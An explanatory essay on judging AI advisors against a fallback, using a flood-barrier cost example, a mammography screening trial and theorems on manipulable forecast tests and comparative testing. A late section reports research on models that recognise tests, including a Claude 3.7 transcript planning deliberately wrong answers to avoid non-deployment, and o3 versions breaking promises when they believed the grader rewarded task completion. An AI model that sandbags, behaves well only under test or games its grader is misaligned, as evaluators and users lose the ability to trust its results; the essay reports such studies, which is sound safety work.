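# Relying on AI advisors when no model can be certified correct on its own

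## Rejecting advice means using something else

AI models now supply forecasts and recommendations to radiologists, weather services and many people with everyday questions about money or health. Anyone who receives this advice has to decide whether to act on it. One way to decide is to certify the model, which means establishing from its record alone that its probabilities are correct. Theorists have shown that no test can do this reliably without further assumptions, because a forecaster who knows nothing can choose forecasts that pass. A simpler difficulty would remain even with a good test, because a person who rejects the model's advice still has to act on some other basis.

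An *advisor* is any source of forecasts or recommendations, human or AI. The *fallback* is whatever the decision maker would act on after rejecting the advisor. It may be a second model, a colleague's opinion, an old rule or doing nothing.

A tester who concludes that an expert's model is false then turns to another expert or to her own intuition, and either way she probably relies, implicitly, on "an alternative (possibly untested) model". Kavaler and Smorodinsky raised this difficulty in *On comparison of expert* (2017) against most earlier work on testing experts, which had tried to determine whether a forecaster's model is correct or false. In a follow-up, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), they added that a decision maker who dismisses her only expert is left with "her own unsubstantiated beliefs", and may do worse with them. They concluded that comparing advisors is often a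 more natural task than judging whether one of them is correct.

### The flood barrier

Suppose a flood office decides every week whether to close a barrier. Closing it causes a loss of 1 unit and stops any flood. A flood that arrives while the barrier is open causes a loss of 10 units. Floods come in 8% of weeks. The *payoff* of an action is its value to the decision maker once the outcome is known, and a loss is a negative payoff. Every payoff here is negative or zero, so the office wants the smallest average loss.

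Without a forecast, the office can close the barrier every week, at a cost of 1, or never close it, at an average cost of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, gives the general rule for someone who knows only how often an event happens, which is to take precautions if the cost of protection divided by the loss is below the event's frequency. Here that ratio is 0.1 and the frequency is 0.08, so never closing the barrier is the office's best option without a forecast, and therefore its fallback.

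Now an AI offers alarms. It catches 75% of floods and raises a false alarm in 10% of dry weeks.

| Kind of week | Share of weeks | Cost if the office never closes | Cost if it follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, alarm | 6% | 10 | 1 |
| Flood, no alarm | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| Dry, alarm | 9.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Dry, no alarm | 82.8% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average per week** | | **0.8** | **0.352** |

Following the AI costs 0.06 + 0.2 + 0.092 = 0.352 a week, less than half of what the fallback costs. But the AI is wrong in 11.2% of weeks (it misses a flood in 2% and raises a false alarm in 9.2%), while always predicting "no flood" is wrong in 8%. An office that chose the more accurate option would therefore always predict "no flood" and pay an extra 0.448 a week, or about 23 units a year.

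A perfect forecast would cost 0.08 a week, since the office would close only when a flood was coming. The AI therefore saves 0.448 of a possible 0.72, or 62%. The relative value formula in *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, gives the same figure.

The result depends on how much a flood costs relative to closing. If an unprotected flood cost 2 instead of 10, following the AI would cost 0.192 a week and never closing would cost 0.16, so the office should ignore the alarms. The two policies break even when a flood costs about 2.5 times as much as closing. Above roughly 42 times, the floods the AI misses cost so much that closing every week is cheaper than following it.

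The result depends just as much on the fallback. Suppose the office already had a rule, "close when the river gauge passes the red mark", which caught 90% of floods and closed the barrier needlessly in 20% of dry weeks. The rule's expected loss would be 0.336 a week, so the same AI, with the same record, would be slightly worse than the rule.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published three months of tornado predictions, more than 96% of which were correct. Critics soon pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2% (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Finley had predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23. His forecasts would still have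 been worth using at the flood office's prices of 1 unit per precaution and 10 per unprotected event. Taking 100 precautions and being unprotected for 23 tornadoes would have cost 330 units, while taking no precautions against any of the 51 tornadoes would have cost 510.

Counting right and wrong answers also discards information when an advisor gives probabilities. Calibration and the Brier score keep that information. An advisor is *calibrated* if events it gives probability *p* happen in about a fraction *p* of cases, so that floods follow about 30% of its "30%" forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always announces 60% and another always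 announces 10%. Neither is correct, but their expected Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.41, so the first is the better choice for anyone who has to follow one of them.

Good calibration alone would not help the flood office. An advisor who announced "8%" every week would be perfectly calibrated, but the office would never close the barrier, because closing it is worthwhile only when the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. That advisor's Brier score would be 0.0736. The AI's alarms carry more information. A flood comes in 39% of the weeks with an alarm and in 2.4% of the weeks without one, and forecasting those two probabilities would give a Brier score of 0.056. Most of the AI's alarms are false, but the office should still close the barrier on every one, since 39% is far above 10%.

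A Brier score measures how well a forecast matches what happened, but not how much it helps someone decide. *Forecast verification* follows the meteorologist Allan Murphy in calling the first the forecast's quality and the second its value. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value.

The gap between a model's accuracy and its value as an advisor widens when a person decides whether to follow the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) measures an AI advisor by what it adds to an expert working alone, after subtracting the time she spends on advice that contradicts her own judgement. On that measure, a less accurate model can be the better advisor if it is strong where the expert is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial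 in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. This was a single trial on written cases, and the model is now old, but it is a clear example of a highly accurate model adding almost nothing to the fallback, which here was the doctors' own judgement.

### A trial against a working fallback

The fallback in the flood example is poor. Breast cancer screening in Sweden has a good one, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. The MASAI trial compared double reading with a procedure that uses AI, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the trial's final results.

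*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image. If the software failed to process an examination, radiologists fell back on the standard reading. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, with a required minimum of 3 detected cancers per 1,000 in the AI group. The rate in that group was 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading, and the trial continued.

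Over the whole trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers and double reading caught 73.8%. (The total includes cancers found at screening and "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next round.) Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with double reading, with 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

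The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had planned to accept the new procedure as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. They chose that margin with the saved workload in mind, in effect weighing radiologists' time against additional interval cancers, much as the flood office weighs the consequences of a closure.

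The gain in detection is probably real, but its benefit to patients is less certain than the percentages suggest. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the 80.5% is 338 of 420 cancers and the 73.8% is 262 of 355. Random assignment should put about the same number of tumours in each group. Unless chance explains the 65 extra cancers in the first group, similar tumours in the other group had not yet been found, and some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

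This trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, with a radiologist reading every mammogram in both, so nobody had to establish that the software's risk scores were correct. The result holds for programmes that would otherwise use double reading. Wolczynski and colleagues note that cost kept double reading from spreading widely in the United States, so an American clinic with one reader per image would be comparing the AI with single reading instead.

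### Objections from the side of the fallback

Kavaler and Smorodinsky were right to write "possibly untested", because some fallbacks have a long record. Before the Swedish trial, a meta-analysis had found that double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A decision maker who keeps a procedure like that and rejects a new one is relying on something tested, which weakens the argument. How much it does so depends on the margin between the two options. If the flood office doubts that the AI catches 75% of floods, it may still do better by using the AI than by never closing. With false alarms unchanged, the AI would have to catch fewer than 13% of floods before never closing became cheaper. But the gauge rule is already slightly cheaper than using the AI, so the same doubt would be enough reason to keep that rule. Such doubts are reasonable. Sánchez cites a sepsis-prediction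 model that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without.

Calling every fallback a model is also an overstatement. Never closing the barrier is consistent with any belief that puts the weekly risk of a flood under 10%, and the office can follow that policy without holding any particular belief about the risk. The comparison is unchanged, because the policy costs 0.8 a week whatever the office believes.

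Whether the office can reverse its choice mostly affects the payoffs. If it could not easily return to its old routine after adopting the AI, it should count that as a disadvantage of adoption. This problem may be hard to foresee, because the old routine can deteriorate when nobody practises it. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may explain the drop. Irreversible losses are harder to handle, because a single bad week can ruin someone even when the average result is good.

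Accountability can be one factor to weigh or a requirement that must be met. Sánchez contrasts a licensed clinician's judgement, for which one identified person is responsible, with an AI system's output, for which responsibility is spread over developers, deployers and users. If the worry is that errors will go uncorrected or victims uncompensated, the flood office can try to estimate that damage and check whether it exceeds the 0.448 a week that the AI saves. If the law requires a named official to take the decision, the office may not hand the barrier to the AI, however much that would save. The official may still read the alarm before deciding.

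Waiting for more information is sometimes a real third option besides accepting or rejecting the advice. If the office can put off closing the barrier until a later river reading, it should evaluate that plan like any other. Waiting to see whether the AI is reliable is different, because the office has to run the barrier in the meantime. Suppose it keeps to its fallback for a year and only records the AI's alarms. If the AI performs as described, the office's losses that year are about 23 units higher than if it had followed the AI, and it sees about four floods, too few to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 90%. Ordinary statistical testing encourages this kind of waiting because, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky observe, it treats the null hypothesis as the status quo. That default is sensible for a hospital where two radiologists read every image, but it leads to large losses for an office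 that never closes its barrier.

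## Why testing one advisor alone cannot certify it

Suppose the flood office waits anyway and records the AI's forecasts until it knows whether they are correct. It needs a test that a well-informed advisor will pass and an ignorant one will fail. The obvious choice is a calibration test, which the advisor passes if, for each probability it forecasts, floods occur about that often.

A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) shows that an advisor who announces the true probabilities will almost surely pass this test in the long run. This holds even if the tester looks only at selected weeks, such as those that follow a flood, as long as she decides whether to include each week before she learns its outcome.

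The test also catches many bad advisors. Foster and Vohra (2011), in the survey *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's findings about pundits. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. These pundits presumably said what they believed, but an advisor who knows the test and only wants to pass it is much harder to catch.

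### Passing the calibration test in ignorance

A weaker test shows how such an advisor can work. Suppose the office checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of floods. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple way to pass. The advisor forecasts a 100% chance of a flood if its past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% if they have been too high, and 50% if they have been neither. The average error then shrinks towards zero, whatever the pattern of floods.

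This trick fails the calibration test, because the office would look at the "100%" weeks separately and find dry ones among them. Every fixed rule can fail the test. An opponent who knows the rule can send a flood whenever the forecast is below 50% and none otherwise, so that every forecast is at least 50 points off. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that the advisor can avoid this failure by randomising its forecasts, so that even this opponent cannot know the next one in advance.

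For example, suppose the advisor forecasts the chance of a flood each week only in multiples of 10%. So far, the weeks when it announced 40% have had 3 more floods than that forecast implies, and the weeks when it announced 50% have had 3 fewer. It now tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 40% and 50%. The table shows the change in its total error.

| Outcome | Coin picks 40% | Coin picks 50% | Average change |
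|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| No flood | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.05 |

The opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other, and the error grows by only 0.05 a week, or 0.005 if the forecasts are 1 point apart instead of 10. If some forecast has no error, the advisor can simply announce it. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists. Floods cannot come in fewer than 0% of the "0%" weeks or in more than 100% of the "100%" weeks, so somewhere on the scale a surplus of floods at one forecast must turn into a shortfall at the next. When the two errors differ in size, the advisor favours the forecast with the smaller error.

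*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) proves that an ignorant advisor, consulting only its own record, can keep its expected calibration error to at most 1/*N* after *N*³ periods. For weekly forecasts, that means at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, and 1 point after a million weeks. Hart also reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

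Theorists call a test *manipulable* if an advisor who knows nothing can pass it by choosing forecasts strategically. More detailed calibration tests are manipulable too, such as when the office checks calibration separately after wet weeks, after dry weeks and in odd weeks. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, an ignorant advisor can eventually satisfy any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

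### Sandroni's theorem

Calibration might simply be a poor test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the trouble is much more general. His theorem needs these assumptions:

- In each period one of finitely many outcomes occurs, and the advisor announces probabilities beforehand.
- The test uses only the announced forecasts and the outcomes, and it ends in a pass or a fail after a fixed number of periods.
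- The test rarely rejects the truth. Whatever process generates the outcomes, an advisor who announces that process's probabilities passes with a probability of at least, say, 95%. The tester rules out no process in advance.
- The advisor knows the test, may randomise, and has as much computing power as it needs.
- The outcomes cannot depend on a random draw that the advisor has yet to make.

Under these assumptions, some randomised forecasting method passes with at least 95% probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game.

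1. Nature, an imaginary opponent, chooses the process that generates the floods, and the advisor chooses a way of forecasting. The advisor wins one point from nature if it passes and nothing if it fails, so its expected winnings equal its probability of passing.
2. Suppose nature had to choose first and reveal its choice. It could randomise, for instance by tossing a coin between a process with a 10% chance of a flood every week and one with a 30% chance. But that lottery is itself a process. It gives a 20% chance of a flood in the first week. In the second week the chance is 25% if the first brought a flood and about 19% if it did not. The advisor can work out these probabilities and announce them. Since they are true, it passes with a probability of at least 95%.
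3. The minimax theorem says that, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, the advisor can guarantee itself as much by moving first as by moving second. John von Neumann proved this for finite games. Sandroni uses Ky Fan's extension, because a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1, and the test's fixed deadline provides the continuity that the extension requires.
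4. The advisor therefore has a single randomised strategy that passes with a probability of at least 95% against everything nature could do, including producing one particular sequence for certain.

The argument depends on the minimax step. Hart, who uses it for calibration, points out that it would normally be a logical error to go from "for every strategy of nature there is a good reply" to "there is one reply that is good against every strategy". For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Randomisation makes the step valid here.

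Keeping the test secret from the advisor does not help much. Foster and Vohra observe that an advisor can treat a secret test as a random draw from several known tests. If each of those tests rarely rejects the truth, a test drawn at random from them also rarely rejects it. For this to work, the advisor must know the odds of each test being drawn.

Scoring the forecasts does not certify the advisor either, because the best achievable score depends on the unknown process that produces the floods. The advisor who announced "8%" every week had a Brier score of 0.0736. No advisor could expect to do better if floods came purely at random, but the score would be poor if the river's behavior made floods easy to predict. Scores can still rank two advisors, and tests that compare advisors start from there.

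The assumption about computing power matters. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant advisor could pass only by factoring large numbers, and much commercial cryptography relies on that being difficult. Foster and Vohra conclude that a tester should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated advisor passes a simple test.

### Tests that an ignorant advisor can fail

Shmaya proved that essentially every test based only on the forecasts made and the outcomes is manipulable, even if the test runs forever. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg had already found a way around this in 2006, by requiring the advisor to hand over a complete theory before the first outcome. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) developed this approach further. Such a theory gives the probability of a flood next week after every possible history, including histories that never happen.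 For one year of weekly flood forecasts, it contains 2⁵² − 1 probabilities, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

For each theory, the tester marks in advance a set of outcome sequences that are practically impossible if the theory is true, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. An informed advisor is therefore almost certain to pass. Olszewski and Sandroni chose the sets so that an ignorant advisor who picks a theory at random, by any method, is certain to be rejected on some sequences. (Dekel and Feinberg's earlier result needed the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle.) Human advisors seldom have a complete theory to hand over, but an AI model with fixed weights comes closer because a tester can run it on invented histories.

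Even with a complete theory, rejecting an ignorant advisor can take arbitrarily long. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved this in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* for every test that rarely rejects the truth. Suppose such a test is stopped in week 5,000 and passes every advisor it has not yet rejected. The shortened test is more lenient than the original, so it still rarely rejects the truth. It also has a deadline, so the minimax argument applies again, and an ignorant advisor has a strategy that will probably survive all 5,000 weeks, or 96 years. If the deadline were a million weeks, a different strategy would probably survive that too. A guarantee of eventual rejection therefore doesn't help an office that has to decide by a particular date.

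A tester who wants a verdict by a fixed date has to reject some theories without testing them. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) works out when this helps. Sandroni's proof requires that the advisor be allowed to announce nature's lottery as its theory. Suppose the office accepts only theories in which floods strike independently, with the same chance every week. The lottery between 10% and 30% breaks this rule, because its probabilities change after a flood. The advisor therefore has to commit to a single number, and if it is only guessing, nature can choose a different one.

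Permitting only two processes is not enough, since an advisor who picked one at random would be right half the time. Pomatto's exact condition is that some lottery over the permitted processes can be distinguished almost perfectly from each of them. When it holds, the office can compare the advisor with an imaginary rival who forecasts from that lottery. It computes a *likelihood ratio*, the probability the advisor gave to what happened divided by the probability the rival gave to it, and the advisor passes if the ratio is above one. The number of observations needed depends on the theory, and the tester knows it beforehand.

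Without restrictions on the theories, an ignorant advisor can easily pass a test of this kind. Ten weeks can produce 1,024 sequences of flood and dry weeks. The advisor picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and copies the rival's probabilities for the rest, raising each slightly so that they still add up to 1. The advisor fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

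Some useful restrictions meet Pomatto's condition. One permits all processes in which next week's chance of a flood depends only on this week's outcome, and another permits all processes in which the past gradually loses its influence. But an office cannot test anyone this way if it treats its own river model as a rough guide and permits every theory within a certain distance of it. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) constructed a non-manipulable test for processes in which the order of outcomes carries no information. Their test needs only weekly forecasts, but the 5,000-week argument applies to those processes too.

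Restricting the theories makes an informed advisor fail if the truth lies outside the permitted set. A tight restriction also makes the advisor less necessary. If floods came with a constant chance, the office could estimate that chance from old flood records. Olszewski and Sandroni make the same point about any simple family of processes.

A tester can rely on her own beliefs about theories instead of excluding some of them. In Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), she starts with prior probabilities for each process and derives her own weekly forecasts from these as the data come in. The advisor passes if the likelihood ratio of its forecasts to hers eventually stays above 1, and if its forecasts keep differing from hers by enough that the squared differences add up to infinity. Without the second condition, an ignorant advisor could make risky forecasts until the ratio rose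 above 1 and then copy the tester's forecasts forever.

An ignorant advisor that must keep giving different forecasts from the tester's will fail. Suppose the tester puts the chance of a flood at 50% every week and the advisor puts it at 60%. Each flood multiplies the ratio of the advisor's likelihood to the tester's by 1.2, and each dry week multiplies it by 0.8, so a flood and a dry week together multiply it by 0.96. If the tester is right, the ratio drifts towards zero. Stewart proves that, according to the tester's prior, an ignorant advisor fails with probability 1.

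That guarantee depends on how good the prior is. Informed advisors also fail the test when the tester's own forecasts approach the truth quickly, but this does little harm because she then hardly needs them. Time is again the more serious limitation for the flood office, because both conditions concern an endless record and no finite number of weeks can show whether they hold.

### How far this applies to AI models

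Sandroni's theorem describes what an advisor could do if it knew the test and aimed only to pass. An ordinary flood-forecasting model is trained to fit past river levels, not to pass a test whatever nature does. Its developers can freeze it and score it on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in training. If future weeks resemble the held-out ones, the scores will quickly show whether the model misses most floods. Sandroni's tester makes no such assumption about nature, so the usefulness of held-out data does not contradict his theorem. Held-out data still cannot show that the model's probabilities are correct, but they can rule out many bad models.

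Selection can produce models with misleading test results even if nobody intends it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to eliminate fast replicators by measuring replication in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test run a similar risk.

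The paper's main concern is AI systems that can recognise a test. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times, and initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, passing every test would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise tests and misbehaved only in real use, it would pass as often as a safe one, and the chance of misalignment would still be 50%.

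When the paper appeared, there was some evidence that models could recognize tests. In one transcript the paper reproduces, Claude 3.7, an early-2025 Anthropic model, read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted correct ones.

Models can also learn to seek their grader's approval. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims at what users want, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

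The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one of the transcripts the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

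One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke a promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

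The copies started out identical, so comparing them gives good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the difference. The comparison does not show how often released models behave this way. The o3 versions lacked safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that documents about promises made both copies more honest overall, so the gap between their rates is more informative than either rate alone.

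This behaviour is a different problem from the one Sandroni's theorem describes. His advisor knows nothing about the outcomes and passes by randomising its forecasts, whereas the o3 versions were capable programmers whose conduct depended on what they believed the grader wanted. The theorem would hold even if no AI model ever behaved like this, and a perfect test of forecasts would not stop a model from behaving differently after the test.

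How much the flood office should worry about these experiments depends on how it grades the AI. If every forecast concerns a real coming week and the office may act on any of them, there is no separate test for the model to recognise. If the grade is a Brier score based on whether the flood came, the model maximises its expected grade by reporting the probability it actually arrived at. Both problems, recognisable tests and a reward for misreporting, return if the staff instead rate the model's written explanations or test it on old floods it may have read about in training.

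## Testing advisors against each other

An office with two advisors can test which one forecasts better without deciding whether either is correct. Pomatto's test uses a likelihood ratio to compare an advisor with an imaginary rival, and the ratio works just as well for two real advisors. The ratio starts at 1. After each week, the office multiplies it by the probability the first advisor gave to that week's outcome and divides it by the probability the second advisor gave.

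Suppose the river rises in 60% of weeks, and each week the first advisor forecasts a 60% chance of a rise while the second forecasts 50%. As in the earlier example, the ratio is multiplied by 1.2 when the river rises and by 0.8 when it does not, so its logarithm grows on average by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 a week. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching it takes roughly 150 weeks, or almost three years. Bad luck can make it take longer. After 150 weeks there is still about an 11% chance that the second advisor is ahead, and the office would have to allow about 400 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing 20 to 1.

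Evidence accumulates faster when the forecasts differ more. Suppose the flood AI forecasts 39% with every alarm and 2.4% in every other week, while its rival always forecasts 8%.

| Kind of week | Share of weeks | AI's probability for the outcome | Rival's probability | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, alarm | 6% | 39% | 8% | 4.9 |
| Flood, no alarm | 2% | 2.4% | 8% | 0.30 |
| Dry, alarm | 9.2% | 61% | 92% | 0.66 |
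| Dry, no alarm | 82.8% | 97.6% | 92% | 1.06 |

The logarithm now grows by about 0.082 a week, so the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in about 37 weeks. A year of records was too short to measure the AI's catch rate, but it will often be long enough to show that the AI forecasts better than a constant forecast of 8%.

### Why a wrong advisor rarely gets far ahead

If one advisor's probabilities are correct, the other has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever leading by 20 to 1. When the wrong advisor first reaches that lead, it has given the sequence of outcomes so far at least 20 times the probability that the correct advisor gave it. The wrong advisor's probabilities for all such sequences add up to at most 1, so the correct advisor's add up to at most 1/20. Because the correct advisor's probabilities are the true ones, their sum is the chance that such a lead ever occurs. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove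 the corresponding inequality for infinite sequences of outcomes.

The same bound follows from treating the ratio as a gambler's wealth. In the river example, the wrong advisor's lead is multiplied by 0.83 when the river rises and by 1.25 when it does not. The average factor is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, as in a fair bet, and a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. ERCIM News describes statistical testing as betting in a casino, where the statistician's wealth dwindles if the hypothesis under test is true and can grow exponentially if it is false.

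Because the bound covers the whole record, the office may check the ratio every week and stop whenever it likes. The weeks need not be independent, and each advisor may react to the other's past forecasts. But the bound applies to a single pair of advisors, so if 20 wrong advisors are tested against a correct one, the office has to require a ratio of 400 to 1 to keep the total risk at 1 in 20. That only doubles the waiting time, since the logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20.

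### Identifying the informed advisor

The bound limits false verdicts but does not guarantee a correct one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) address this in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, with a test that picks the advisor who assigned the higher likelihood to the observed outcomes. They assume that one advisor knows the true probabilities, but the tester does not need to know them. With high probability, either the test picks the informed advisor or the other advisor's forecasts were close to the informed one's in all but a fixed number of periods. That number depends on the precision the tester wants, not on the process or the other advisor's strategy.

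If the two advisors have differed by at least 10 percentage points in 600 weeks, the chance that the correct one is behind is below 5%, whatever process produces the floods. (Each such week multiplies the expected square root of the wrong advisor's lead by at most √0.99, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.) For differences of 1 point, reaching the same bound takes about 60,000 weeks, but an office that cannot tell two such advisors apart usually loses little by following the wrong one.

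This result is compatible with Sandroni's theorem, whose proof relies on an advisor being able to announce the probabilities of nature's lottery. Suppose a fresh coin toss each week sets the chance of a flood at 10% or 30%. An advisor who says 20% every week describes this process correctly, so a test of that advisor alone has to pass it. But a rival who sees the coin can say 10% or 30% to match each toss, and leads by 20 to 1 after about 92 weeks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation for the reversal is that once somebody knows which process nature drew, the lottery no longer reduces to a single process.

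The exception for close forecasts is necessary. If nature tosses the coin only once and keeps the result, the advisor who announces the lottery's probabilities never trails an informed rival by more than 2 to 1, because the lottery gives half its weight to the true process. But that advisor typically learns which process it faces within about half a year, and its forecasts are then nearly as good as the rival's.

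### Checking calibration against the other advisor

An ordinary calibration test would pass both the flood AI and the advisor who always says 8%. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a *cross-calibration* test, which groups periods by the combination of forecasts the advisors gave and checks each advisor's calibration within every group. In the paper's example, one advisor puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. If they give this pair of forecasts often enough, at least one of them must fail, because unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods.

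The flood office would split the weeks into those when the AI forecast 39% and those when it forecast 2.4%. Floods come in 39% of the first group and 2.4% of the second, so the AI passes in both and the constant 8% forecast fails in both. The test can therefore detect an advisor that is calibrated but leaves out information its rival has.

An informed advisor passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. Feinberg and Stewart also prove that, when an informed advisor is present, any strategy for an ignorant one fails with probability 1 under all but a "small" set of true processes. "Small" is meant topologically (the set is of the *first category*), which means roughly that the set is full of gaps. Such a set can still have high probability. For instance, the outcome sequences on which a given forecasting rule is calibrated form a small set, yet if the rule is correct, the actual sequence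 falls in that set with probability 1. The theorem therefore does not establish how often an ignorant advisor would pass in practice.

Their test also lacks the fixed time limit of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's. An ignorant advisor who fails will probably fail in finite time, but no single deadline is guaranteed to work for every process. The number of groups is also a practical obstacle. With forecasts rounded to ten levels, two advisors create up to 100 groups and five create up to 100,000, so most groups would stay nearly empty for decades of weekly forecasts. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem by combining all the weeks into one number.

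### Three requirements and the test they imply

Kavaler and Smorodinsky start from what a comparison test ought to do and work out which tests do it. They allow three verdicts: the first advisor is better informed, the second is, or the result is inconclusive. They ask for these properties:

- *Anonymous*: swapping the advisors' names swaps the verdict and changes nothing else.
- *Error-free*: if one advisor's probabilities are correct, the test has no chance of naming the other.
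- *Reasonable*: if one advisor gives some set of outcome sequences a positive probability and the other gives it zero, the first must see a positive chance that one of those sequences occurs and the test names it.

A test that always answers "inconclusive" is anonymous and error-free, and the third property excludes it.

They show that one test has all three properties. It ranks an advisor higher if the ratio of the rival's likelihood to that advisor's approaches zero as the record grows forever, and it is inconclusive otherwise. The test is essentially unique. If any other anonymous and reasonable test has a positive chance of giving a different verdict on some pair of advisors, it makes an error on that pair.

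Each of the two earlier tests fails one requirement. A comparison based on cross-calibration, which picks an advisor if it passes and its rival fails, is anonymous and error-free but not reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is anonymous and reasonable but not error-free. Suppose the informed advisor forecasts a 60% chance that the river will rise in the first week, the other forecasts 50%, and they agree forever after. If the river does not rise that week, which has a 40% chance, the ignorant advisor's likelihood stays higher for good, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test picks the wrong advisor. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test stays inconclusive here. Picking the wrong advisor does no practical harm in this case, since both now give the same forecasts, and an office that must choose one may well prefer a test that always picks one.

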